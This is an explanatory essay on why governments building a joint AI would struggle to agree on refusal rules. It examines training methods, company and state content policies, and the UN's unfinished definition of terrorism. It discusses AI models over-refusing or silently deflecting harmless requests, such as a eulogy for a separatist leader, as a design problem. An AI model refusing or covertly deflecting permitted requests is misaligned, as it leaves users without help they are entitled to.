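# Why states that disagree about harmful content would struggle to agree on what an AI should refuse

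## What is a refusal rule, and why would a joint AI project need a shared one?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not let them answer every request. A user who asks for a nerve gas recipe gets a refusal, meaning that the model explicitly declines to give the help or content requested. A deflection withholds the help without openly refusing, for example by changing the subject or pointing to an official website. A refusal rule is a developer's written instruction about which requests a model should decline, whether it addresses the model or the people who train it. Most refusal rules cover a harm category, a named class of content or conduct such as terrorism or disinformation. They are usually part of a behavior specification, a longer document on how the model should act in general. OpenAI calls its version a model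 spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

States' criminal laws define many of the same categories differently. The United Nations has negotiated for decades over a general definition of terrorism without success. A private company doesn't need to resolve these differences, because it writes the rules for its own model and settles the doubtful cases itself. But states that built a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) together would have to agree on what it refuses. Researchers and policy groups have proposed such projects, which member states would own and govern jointly, but none exists as of December 2026.

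### How a category becomes a refusal

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a three-minute speech honoring a separatist leader, to read in a community hall on the anniversary of his death. His movement fought a government for independence, and some of its members planted bombs. That government still calls the movement terrorist, while a neighboring country has named streets after him. The request is harmless, since the speech would contain no instructions and no call to violence.

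The process starts when someone at the developer writes a policy such as "do not produce content that glorifies terrorism". A person or a system must then match requests to it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind GPT-5, in which OpenAI assumes that every safety-related prompt already has a category and that each category has its own specification of safe and unsafe output. That assumption hides the first act of interpretation, which is choosing the category. The speech would face a strict specification if it were classed as "terrorism", while "ceremonial writing" might have no specification at all.

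Next come examples. In the most common approach, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, explain it, human labellers see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, typically with limited instructions. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second system that gives each reply a score r. The scores have to satisfy

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

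Suppose labellers choose between the speech and a polite refusal. If seven in ten choose the speech, the fitted gap is about 0.85 in its favor, and later training pushes the chatbot toward writing it. If the developer recruits labellers in the capital that the leader fought against, seven in ten might choose the refusal, and the gap would favor the refusal by the same amount. Neither group has broken the written rule. The label records only the choice, so nobody can later tell whether a labeller objected to the leader, the movement or the prose.

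Written principles can replace most of the human labels. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares the replies against a list of principles. The principles still need interpreting, but the model does it. In Anthropic's description, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model drew one principle from the list for each comparison rather than weighing them all. A principle about respect for cultural heritage would favor the speech, and one against praise for violent groups would favor the refusal. Buyl and colleagues sort such comparisons into consensus, where every relevant principle favors the same reply; conflict, where principles favor different replies; and indifference, where none of them decides. In two widely used safety datasets, they found that labellers had a great deal of room for judgment and often went against the principles even in cases of consensus.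 Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, concludes that a longer list cannot solve the problem, since somebody still has to decide which principle governs the case. That is convincing for the speech, but it matters much less for the nerve gas recipe, because almost any list of principles would favor refusing it.

Training then turns these judgments into habits. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, developers paste the category's specification next to the prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and keep the resulting reasoning and answer, unless a judge model with access to the same specification finds the answer unsafe. They then train the new model to produce that reasoning and answer from the original prompt alone, so that it learns to reason about the specification without having it in view. It learns three kinds of reply: a full answer, general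 guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage the model writes its own replies and earns a reward

r = h × s,

where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the specification, both from 0 to 1.

Suppose the speech has h = 0.9, while a refusal that offers a neutral biography has h = 0.4 and s = 1, so the refusal earns 0.4. If a grader thinks the speech glorifies terrorism and gives it s = 0.2, the speech earns 0.18 and the model learns to refuse. If the grader sees ordinary mourning and gives it s = 1, the speech earns 0.9 and the model learns to write it. The model switches from refusing to writing at s ≈ 0.44, although no policy team wrote down that threshold.

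OpenAI designed this scheme to move away from crude yes-or-no refusals, and the idea is sound for technical requests. The test for illicit wrongdoing became whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model can explain a subject in outline and leave out the dangerous detail. A eulogy has no such detail to remove, because the government in question objects to the honor itself, which is what makes the speech a eulogy. A model that provides a dry biography instead, without mentioning the substitution, is deflecting the request.

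Interpreters who read the same specification can still disagree about what it requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three 2025 AI models from different companies the whole of OpenAI's published specification and asked them to judge whether particular replies complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. The three scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification's wording. Everyday requests would presumably produce more agreement, because the researchers had built the prompts to set one value against another, but the request for the speech does the same.

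The last step is a set of filters around the model, separate programs that check the prompt on its way in and the reply on its way out. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote out categories, had a model without refusal training generate harmful and harmless examples of each, and trained filters on the results. The output filter reassesses the reply at every token, or word fragment, and can stop it halfway. A filter of this design that covered terrorism could let the speech begin and cut it off in the second paragraph. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) starts from written rules that set out what to block and which legitimate contexts to preserve, among them historical discussion and journalism. Such rules are a real improvement on a bare category name, but somebody still has to decide whether a eulogy is historical discussion.

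### Four questions behind every refusal rule

To interpret the category in this example, a person had to answer four questions that anyone drafting a refusal rule has to settle.

1. Which act does the rule cover? The part of a definition that settles this is its core act. For the speech, the choice is between praise for a person, praise for violence, and calls for more violence.
2. Who or what is exempt? An exclusion clause settles this. It might protect historians and journalists, or people who fought for independence.
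3. Which named cases fall under the rule? Many states and some companies use a designation list, an official list of groups or persons they treat as terrorist or extremist. The speech then turns on whether the leader's movement is on the list, and on whose list it is.
4. Who decides in doubt? It could be a labeller, a policy team, a judge model, a board of governments or a court.

If a drafter skips one of the first three questions, the labeller or the judge model will answer it, usually without giving a reason, which is why the fourth question matters so much. Buyl and colleagues compare labellers with court judges, who also apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw. But legal precedents develop gradually, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas a model can repeat a labeller's interpretation across millions of conversations as soon as the developer deploys it.

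How several deciders combine their votes also matters. Zhang and colleagues looked at the prompts on which OpenAI's models differed most and counted how often all five models fell short of the specification. The figure was 9.7% when a majority of the three judges had to find fault with a reply, and 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. Both counts used the same specification, replies and judges. Governments that share a model would face a similar choice between majority rule and a veto for each member.

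### What the proposals say about who writes the rules

The reward formula above takes only one value of s per reply. If one member government would score the speech at 0.2 and another at 1, a single training run can use either number, or a compromise that matches neither government's view. The members could avoid this by sharing only pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and doing the later stages separately. They would then have several models, each with its own set of refusals. So the need for a shared refusal rule depends on how much of the training process the members share, and most proposals are vague on that point.

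Governments have so far worked together on other AI matters. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The initiative in IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) concerns AI for scientific discovery and researchers' access to computing power. Perhaps the nearest thing to a joint project is Tapestry, which AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* describes as a network of institutions, including ones from Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but its participants are research bodies, not governments.

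The best-known label for a joint project is "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together, but people use it for different things. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, means a single civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes one facility for all frontier training runs, overseen by an international inspectorate. In Brussels the label means a European laboratory, and *CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), promises systems "aligned with European values". That phrase does not specify who would turn those values into rules, and European states do not all ban the same speech. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026) argues against all these proposals, on the grounds that the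 version with a realistic chance is a new laboratory that trails the leaders, and that governments would do better to agree on red lines and inspections. Such an agreement would require common prohibitions on the most dangerous developments, but states would not have to agree on contested requests such as whether an AI should write a particular eulogy.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the most sweeping plan. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the work humans can.) *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty making it the only body in the world allowed to train advanced AI above a threshold of 10^24 computing operations. Powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it, and every other country could join. The proposal covers background checks, air gaps and the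 sharing of benefits, but it contains no voting rule and doesn't say who would write the behavior specification. This is because safety in the paper mainly means that the system stays under control and does not leak, but the omission is still a large one for a body that would hold a monopoly and admit every government. A companion plan, *Taking control* (2023), adds that world leaders and AI experts would determine which innovation is safe and beneficial, but gives no procedure for cases where they disagree. Andrea Miotti has since taken a harder position, calling for governments to ban superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

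Other plans limit membership more narrowly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an American-led partnership of companies and governments, limited to the United States and its allies. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) leave out both the United States and China and address "bridge powers", countries with talent and computing power but not enough of either to reach the frontier alone. They warn that countries which import American or Chinese models also import foreign choices about which behaviors to reinforce or suppress, but they do not say who would make those choices inside the partnership. They assume that members share an interest in protecting "their values and way of life", and they want to avoid the lengthy search for consensus that slowed earlier multinational projects. They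 also expect companies in the member countries to concentrate on post-training, the later stages of training, which mostly shape what a model refuses. If so, much of the disagreement would move to those companies and their national laws.

The only plan here that puts the behavior specification to a vote is modeled on Intelsat, the organization that Western states founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed a further 12.5% from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. The research group's list of details still to settle for an AI version included membership, voting shares and enforcement, but not the model's behavior. Ten months later, the group had a draft treaty. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026),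 which its author calls work in progress, proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The essay leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, and the treaty text invites Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei", so deciding who can join already means taking a position on a territorial dispute.

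Votes would follow equity, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight founders together. Constraints on the "model spec" count as a major decision and need two-thirds of the votes; the essay's summary, though not the draft treaty, also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If the threshold is two-thirds of all equity, the United States would need another 14.7 points, which is nearly everything the other founders hold, unless later buyers help. It could also block any constraint by itself. But the draft's only example of a constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to a single country or person, and the only misuse it specifically mentions is help with catastrophic plans such as novel bioweapons. A company under contract would do the development work and would presumably write the rest of the spec. All other decisions pass by simple majority, which the United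 States has alone. The United States would therefore need allies to adopt a refusal rule on terrorism if the rule counts as a constraint on the model spec, but not if it counts as an ordinary detail, and the draft assigns nobody to decide which it is.

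## What do the refusal rules of today's AI systems leave undefined?

A company drafting the behavior specification for a joint project would probably start by copying existing rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude address the models themselves, and each company also has usage policies that bind its customers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, scores chatbots on twelve categories of hazard in its AILuminate benchmark. Governments have also written rules. China's Interim Measures have governed public generative AI services since August 2023, and its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, lists the risks that providers should prevent. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the language models that federal agencies buy.

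Most of these texts mention terrorism, and none of them defines it.

A rule for the model works differently from a rule for its customers. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks every instruction by authority. No customer or user can override the "root" rules at the top, while many rules lower down are defaults that a user can change. The usage policies are closer to a contract, and a customer who breaks them can lose access even if the model never refused anything. But these policies also affect training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for which the company removed some policy-violating content from the training data and taught the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. It also quotes Meta's report on Llama 2, which lists "terrorism, theft, human trafficking" among the risks that Meta wanted to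 reduce by training on human preferences. A labeller can recognize theft without much help, but would need to be told whose definition of terrorism to use.

Both OpenAI texts changed in the autumn of 2026. The company rewrote the Model Spec on October 29 around five values, such as minimizing harm and facilitating human agency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same, so the 2025 wording is still a good guide on those points. New usage policies took effect on November 20. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on model training, young people, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access, but none on terrorism.

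| Text | Terrorism | Extremism | Disinformation | Territorial integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Red line; no definition or list | Rule limited to agendas that promote violence (February 2025 version) | Separate rule against targeted political manipulation | Left to a general rule on objectivity (February 2025 version) |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Banned; no definition or list; exceptions by company approval | Not named | Not named; bans on deceit and election interference | Not named |
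| Anthropic, constitution (January 2026) | Not among the absolute prohibitions; left to judgment | Left to judgment | Left to judgment | Left to judgment, with a default of even-handedness |
| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | Banned; no definition or list | Violent extremism banned; no definition | Banned, with examples of the conduct | Not named |
| MLCommons, AILuminate | An example of violent crime | Not a category | Not a category; defamation covers some false statements | Not a category |
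| China, Interim Measures and standard | Promotion banned; no definition or list | Promotion banned; no definition | Banned, with reference to other laws | Inciting separatism and harming national unity banned |
| United States, order of July 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Models must be truthful; no definition of disinformation | Not covered |

### Terrorism and extremism

OpenAI promises in its red lines that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms". The examples include genocide, torture, war crimes, nuclear weapons, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. Treaties define genocide and torture, so a labeller in doubt can consult those definitions. Terrorism has no general treaty definition, but OpenAI lists it alongside them as if it were equally settled. The word "facilitate" narrows the problem somewhat, because facilitating terrorism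 means giving practical help with it, which the eulogy for the separatist leader does not do.

The contract, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), is looser. It bars customers from using the company's services for a list of purposes that includes "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". That clearly covers planning a bombing, and probably recruiting for the group that planned it. It doesn't settle whether an AI may write a eulogy for a movement's leader, a museum caption or a sympathetic novel. Anthropic's usage policy is broader, because it also covers promoting violent extremism and supporting the groups behind it. The eulogy could easily fall under that rule, but only if someone has decided that the leader's movement was a terrorist group.

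OpenAI provides no exclusion clause for independence movements, historians or journalists in this part of its policy. However, it can approve partners to do some things it otherwise forbids, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. It gives work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement as an example. OpenAI says it supports uses that "strengthen democratic governance", and it requires human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

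OpenAI's policy contains two political choices, though an American reader may take it for routine corporate caution. It gives state agencies that use force a route to approval but mentions no comparable route for rebels, however just their cause. It also requires somebody at OpenAI to decide which governments are strengthening democracy. China's government calls its system a "whole-process people's democracy" and would presumably expect to qualify.

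National definitions can also affect what a model refuses, because OpenAI tells its models to operate within applicable law, including local law where it deploys a model locally. The Model Spec's red lines don't include a list of designated groups, but a country's own list could still determine how a model replies there if the law forbids praising the groups on it. When a legal requirement goes beyond the Spec's own limits, the model must state in each response what type of information it left out and why. This is a serious protection for users because it forbids the model from deflecting on legal grounds without telling them.

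The instruction is limited, however, because compliance must be consistent with the red lines, which also cover persecution and the erosion of civic participation. Suppose a government designates a peaceful opposition party as terrorist and requires chatbots to withhold its manifesto. OpenAI would have to make a political judgment about whether this requirement was one of the "applicable legal constraints" or an act of persecution. A company can make that judgment country by country, or withdraw from a market, but a joint project that included the government in question would find it harder to decide.

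Extremism is vaguer still, because it can describe opinions as well as acts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists a rule on extremist agendas that promote violence. The violence condition determines the rule's scope, since some states also prosecute extremism that involves no violence. China's Interim Measures forbid content that promotes terrorism or extremism and attach no such condition to either term. Two states negotiating from the OpenAI and Chinese wordings would share a harm category but disagree about much of what belongs in it.

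MLCommons mostly avoids the issue in its AILuminate test, which has no extremism category and lists terrorism as one example of violent crime, alongside offenses such as murder. A chatbot fails if its reply enables, encourages or endorses such a crime. This is sensible for a test that has to work across many companies, because graders can usually recognize help with a killing without deciding what the killer believed. Some dispute remains, because an armed uprising is a crime under the law of the government it aims to overthrow. A reply that endorses an uprising from fifty years ago might count as endorsing a violent crime or as taking a side in a historical dispute.

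### False information and political persuasion

Disinformation usually means false information spread to deceive. The word does not appear in OpenAI's usage policies, which instead ban particular kinds of conduct: deceit, impersonation, election interference, and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from taking part. Recognizing most of these does not require an official version of the truth. For example, a network of fake accounts is deceptive even when everything it posts is correct.

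OpenAI forbids its models to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups, whether or not the content is true. Political content for a broad or unspecified audience is allowed, whatever the topic. A model may therefore write a persuasive speech for Candidate X, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or a series of posts that uses the economic worries of 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain to stir up anti-government feeling among them. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it should offer general arguments rather than ones tailored to him, since otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

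This appears to be one of the more neutral rules in the document because it applies equally to governments and their opponents, but it is hard to decide what counts as a specific group. OpenAI's own examples of forbidden requests include a request for ways to turn Indian voters against the current administration, so a country's entire electorate can be specific enough. A strict reader could also call the separatist's eulogy targeted, because its audience is a community hall full of people who share an ethnic background and a grievance. A national leader's address to "all citizens" would avoid that problem, but minority movements will run into it more often because they nearly always speak to a particular group.

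The two OpenAI texts also differ. The Model Spec allows a model to write a speech for Candidate X, but the usage policies ban political campaigning, so a campaign that used the speech could break its contract with OpenAI even though the model followed the Spec. A joint project that adopted only one of the texts would get a noticeably different policy on elections from OpenAI's.

Rules about false statements require somebody to determine what is true. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits misinformation and gives examples, such as false medical claims and conspiracy stories aimed at a particular group. MLCommons covers only defamation, which it limits to claims that are verifiably false and likely to damage a person's reputation, so its benchmark leaves out most political falsehoods. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an August 2026 note on new OpenAI guidance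 for questions with false or unsupported premises. Correcting a premise is milder than refusing, but it still requires the model to treat one version of events as established.

China's Interim Measures instead prohibit false and harmful information that laws and regulations already ban. This leaves the definition to the legislature and the regulators, who can change it without amending the AI rules. OpenAI's instruction on local law has a similar effect, except that OpenAI keeps the right to decline.

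The American order sets requirements for the models that agencies may buy, but doesn't tell models to refuse falsehoods or anything else. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Governments might well disagree about which history is accurate, even though few would object to the requirements as written.

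### Territory

The Chinese texts are the only ones in the table with a category for national territory. The Interim Measures prohibit content that incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability, and the national standard includes the same content in its list of risks. Neither text defines separatism or names a territory, but a Chinese regulator does not need them to, because state policy already settles which places are part of China. If the dead leader had fought for a region's independence from China, these rules would forbid the eulogy even if no one in the movement had ever planted a bomb, whereas a rule on terrorism could forbid it only if someone had.

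Chinese regulators have also tried to stop providers from passing by having their models refuse everything that sounds sensitive. The technical document behind the standard, TC260-003 of February 2024, asks providers to keep two sets of test questions, at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, geography, history and heroes. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers on these subjects, so the rule covers what a model says as well as what it refuses.

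OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing comparable. OpenAI asks for an objective point of view in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz's list of its rules. Anthropic asks Claude, in its constitution, to be even-handed on political questions and to prefer neutral terms over loaded ones. Both instructions work well when a user wants a description of a border dispute, because the model can set out both claims. They help much less when the user wants a postal address, a map caption or a one-word answer to which country a city is in.

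### Which phrases are really neutral?

Some refusal rules leave little undefined. OpenAI bans any use that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of "anyone under 18", so a labeller has little to interpret. OpenAI's Model Spec makes sexual content involving minors the only kind of content that a model must never produce, even in fiction. It allows only non-graphic educational discussion and personal accounts of harm. A government could dispute the age limit or the treatment of novels, but its position would have little to do with who its enemies are.

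The rule on dangerous information is nearly as clear. OpenAI forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for making or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it allows no exception for historical or educational purposes. The rule depends on how detailed the answer is, so the requester's cause is irrelevant. But the same sentence also covers steps for "illicit" activities, and what counts as illicit depends on a country's laws. OpenAI's example is methamphetamine, which hardly any state would defend. States would be more likely to disagree about a guide to getting around a national internet filter, since some governments punish people for using circumvention tools and others have paid to develop them.

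Anthropic's constitution lists seven things that Claude must never do. Most concern physical or technical dangers, such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on power grids, and none depends on the word "terrorism". But one forbids helping anybody seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society, and "illegitimate" is open to dispute. To judge legitimacy, Anthropic directs Claude to consider whether people gain power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. These criteria are reasonable, but they are those of a liberal democracy, so a one-party state could accept the ban on illegitimate power grabs and reject all of these criteria.

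The American order makes its choice more openly. It requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor ideological dogmas, and its one example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Its opening section links that label to concepts including systemic racism and unconscious bias, which many social scientists study as empirical questions. A model that discusses these concepts as established findings could therefore breach the neutrality principle, while one that treats them as dogma would take the administration's side. Another part of the order is much closer to neutral. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and it allows companies to comply by disclosing documents such as their specifications. States with very different politics could adopt a similar disclosure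 rule.

A smaller case is OpenAI's instruction that, when a request is ambiguous, its models should assume the user has goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". This is harmless when someone pastes in an error message without comment, but for the eulogy the answer depends on where one looks for the average person, as it did with the labellers.

### Why developers leave the terms open

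OpenAI gives several reasons. The most recent, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as models take more consequential actions, they have to use good judgment in situations that their specific instructions do not address. OpenAI also wants to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Publishing a definition of terrorism would require much of this adjudication, and publishing a list of terrorist groups would require more.

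OpenAI also worries about its models refusing too much. When it released the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, it said that no idea is off limits for discussion unless the model would cause significant harm, and gave terrorism as an example of such harm. The Model Spec warns against avoiding topics in ways that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. OpenAI accepts that some people will misuse the answers its models give. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could ask the shopkeeper's question. OpenAI regards that as misuse by a person, which it can address by acting against the account.

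Anthropic reasons along similar lines but relies on rules even less. In its constitution, it acknowledges that firm rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but objects that they cannot anticipate every situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't fit. Anthropic therefore reserves absolute rules for a few catastrophic cases and tries to cultivate judgment for the rest. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October 2026 revision, if anything, increased the difference.

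These are good reasons for a private company. A fixed definition would also cover legitimate requests from historians and novelists, and a list of groups would go out of date whenever a rebel movement signed a peace agreement or formed a government. Context settles many requests. For example, a student who asks why people joined a militia is easy to tell apart from a recruiter who wants a leaflet.

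Context does not settle whether the militia was a terrorist group, though, and the published examples may not help much. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 text is that many of its new examples have answers that several reasons already support, so they don't teach the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI may have firmer internal guidance, since it says the public Model Spec may not include every detail. A company can keep such guidance private, but the member governments of a joint project would probably insist on reading it, and would then find out which movements it names.

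## Why has the United Nations never agreed on a definition of terrorism?

Diplomats at the United Nations have had a fairly stable description of a terrorist act since 2002. It roughly covers killing people or causing serious damage to intimidate a population or force a government to do something. But the diplomats have never agreed on whose violence it applies to. Some governments want an exemption for people who fight a foreign occupation, some want to include state soldiers, and others reject both demands.

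A labeller therefore could not use a general treaty to decide whether the separatist leader's movement was terrorist. States have agreed on treaties covering particular acts, such as bombings and hostage-taking, and the Security Council has adopted resolutions such as 1373 and 1566, but the convention that would define terrorism is still a draft.

### From the League of Nations to India's proposal

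In October 1934 a gunman assassinated King Alexander of Yugoslavia in Marseille. Italy refused to extradite two suspected organizers because its courts considered the crime political. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, responded in 1937 with a convention that defined terrorism as criminal acts directed against a state and meant to create terror among particular people or the public. Twenty-four states signed it, but only India, then under British rule, ratified it, so it never came into force. The definition largely excluded acts committed by states, and governments still argue over whether a definition should include them.

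The General Assembly took up terrorism in 1972, shortly after Palestinian gunmen killed eleven members of Israel's team at the Munich Olympics. The Secretary-General proposed an agenda item whose 58-word title, given in full in the United Nations' summary of the item's history, *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, combined the prevention of terrorism with a study of its causes in "misery, frustration, grievance and despair". In 1991 the Assembly cut the title to "Measures to eliminate international terrorism", which dropped the causes. But delegations still cite the resolution that made the change, 46/51, when they argue that terrorism is different from a people's struggle against colonial rule or foreign occupation.

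India proposed a general convention in 1996. That December the Assembly set up a committee, open to every member state, that later negotiated it. The work sped up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and by February 2002 the committee had draft wording for nearly every article.

### What counts as a terrorist act

The draft resembles other treaties against international crime. Each member state would have to make the offenses crimes under its own law, and either extradite suspects on its territory or be able to try them itself. It could not accept a political, ideological or religious cause as a justification, and it would have to deny refugee status to people if there were serious reasons to think they had committed an offense. Most purely domestic cases fall outside the draft, so the definition would matter most when a suspect had crossed a border. A sympathetic government could no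 longer let him stay on the grounds that he was a freedom fighter.

Article 2 contains the core act. In the version in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2002), a person commits an offense by unlawfully and intentionally causing, by any means, one of these results:

- death or serious injury to any person
- serious damage to public or private property, including public places, government facilities, transport systems, infrastructure and the environment
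- damage to such property that causes major economic loss or is likely to

The purpose of the conduct, "by its nature or context", must also be to intimidate a population, or to compel a government or an international organization to act or not act. It is also an offense to make a credible threat of an attack, or to attempt, organize or knowingly contribute to one. Eleven years later, the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2013) printed the same paragraphs with only editorial changes.

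This definition is broad. "Any person" includes a soldier, so an attack does not have to harm civilians to count. The attacker does not need a political motive either. An extortionist who poisoned a city's water to make the government pay a ransom would qualify. The definition depends heavily on the word "unlawfully", because the law of war permits some killing that would otherwise be murder, but article 2 does not specify which body of law decides what is unlawful.

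The draft convention mostly leaves out speech. The eulogy for the separatist leader could count as a contribution to an attack only if its author intended to contribute, and either aimed to further the group's criminal activity or knew that the group intended to commit an offense. The article on prevention comes closer to covering speech. It would have states prohibit the illegal activities of people and groups that "encourage, instigate, organize, knowingly finance" attacks. A 2002 proposal would even have deleted "inciting" from the preamble. With a finished convention, a labeller might be able to tell whether the leader's bombings were terrorism, but states would still make their own rules on praising him.

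### The two versions of article 18

Article 18 contains the exclusion clause, and in early 2002 the negotiators had two versions of it. Richard Rowe, the Australian diplomat who coordinated the talks, wrote one. The other came from the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a bloc of mainly Muslim states (now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, or OIC, with 57 members). Both versions begin by preserving the existing rights of "States, peoples and individuals" under international law, and both end with a provision that an exemption does not make an unlawful act lawful or prevent prosecution under other laws. The versions differ in their two middle paragraphs.

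| | Coordinator's text | Islamic Conference's text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt in an armed conflict | "armed forces" | "the parties" |
| Foreign occupation | Not mentioned | Expressly included |
| When a state's military is exempt | When its activities are "governed by other rules of international law" | When its activities are "in conformity with international law" |

"Armed forces" describes a type of organization. Under the law of war, it can include a group that belongs to no state, but only if the group meets certain conditions, such as having a command that answers for its members. In 2013, some delegations preferred "parties", which describes a position in a conflict. They argued that this word would exempt everyone fighting except mercenaries, and that it shifted attention from the actor to the act. According to the United Nations summary of the debate, others replied that the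 law of war defines armed forces well, while a looser term could widen the exemption with unintended consequences.

The phrase about foreign occupation may add very little in law. Supporters of the coordinator's approach pointed out that "armed conflict" already includes occupation, and offered this as evidence that the sides were close. Governments have long resisted the phrase, probably for political reasons. A treaty on terrorism that names occupation would publicly acknowledge that some armed groups have a different status, and a government accused of being an occupier would not want to sign that.

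The last row concerns soldiers. The coordinator's text exempts military activities "governed by" other rules of international law, while the Islamic Conference's text exempts those "in conformity with" international law. A driver who speeds is governed by the speed limit but is not in conformity with it. Similarly, a soldier who commits a crime on duty could keep his exemption under the coordinator's text, because other international rules still apply to him, but he would lose it under the Islamic Conference's text. Both texts introduce the condition with "inasmuch as", and in 2013 delegations discussed whether that meant "because" or "to the extent that". If it means "because", other law is assumed to cover everything a military does on duty, and the exemption is total. If it means "to the extent that", the exemption applies only where the other rules do.

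The draft does not list terrorist groups, so the prosecutors and courts of the country holding a suspect would usually decide whether these words applied to his group. A government that disagreed could ask for arbitration and then go to the International Court of Justice, but any state could opt out of this procedure when it joined. Two countries could therefore ratify the same convention and disagree over whether a man was a terrorist or a soldier, with no court able to settle the dispute.

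### An attack on soldiers in occupied land

Suppose a foreign army occupies a province. A group of residents blows up an army truck, killing three uniformed soldiers, and announces that the attacks will continue until the occupying government withdraws. One of the bombers escapes to a third country that has joined the convention.

The attack fits article 2 because the soldiers are persons, the bombers killed them intentionally, and the announcement shows that they meant to compel a government. The occupying power will add that the killing was unlawful because it was murder under the criminal law in force. Whether the attack counts as terrorism then depends on article 18.

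Under the coordinator's text, the third country has to decide whether the group counts as armed forces. There is a reasonable case that a group with commanders, discipline and a record of following the law of war does, in which case the convention does not apply. Five people with stolen explosives almost certainly don't count, so the third country must extradite the bomber or put the case to its own prosecutors. Many real groups fall in between. States also disagree about the underlying law. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions treats some wars against "alien occupation" as international conflicts and gives the fighters a route to combatant status, but the United States, Israel and India have never joined it.

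Under the Islamic Conference's text, the third country only has to decide whether the group is a party to the conflict. Residents fighting an occupying army can meet that test much more easily, and as the text's supporters read it, even the cousins might. If the group qualifies, the convention creates no duty to hand over the bomber. The occupying power could still charge him with murder and request him under an ordinary extradition treaty, since neither text changes other laws, but the third country would have more freedom to refuse.

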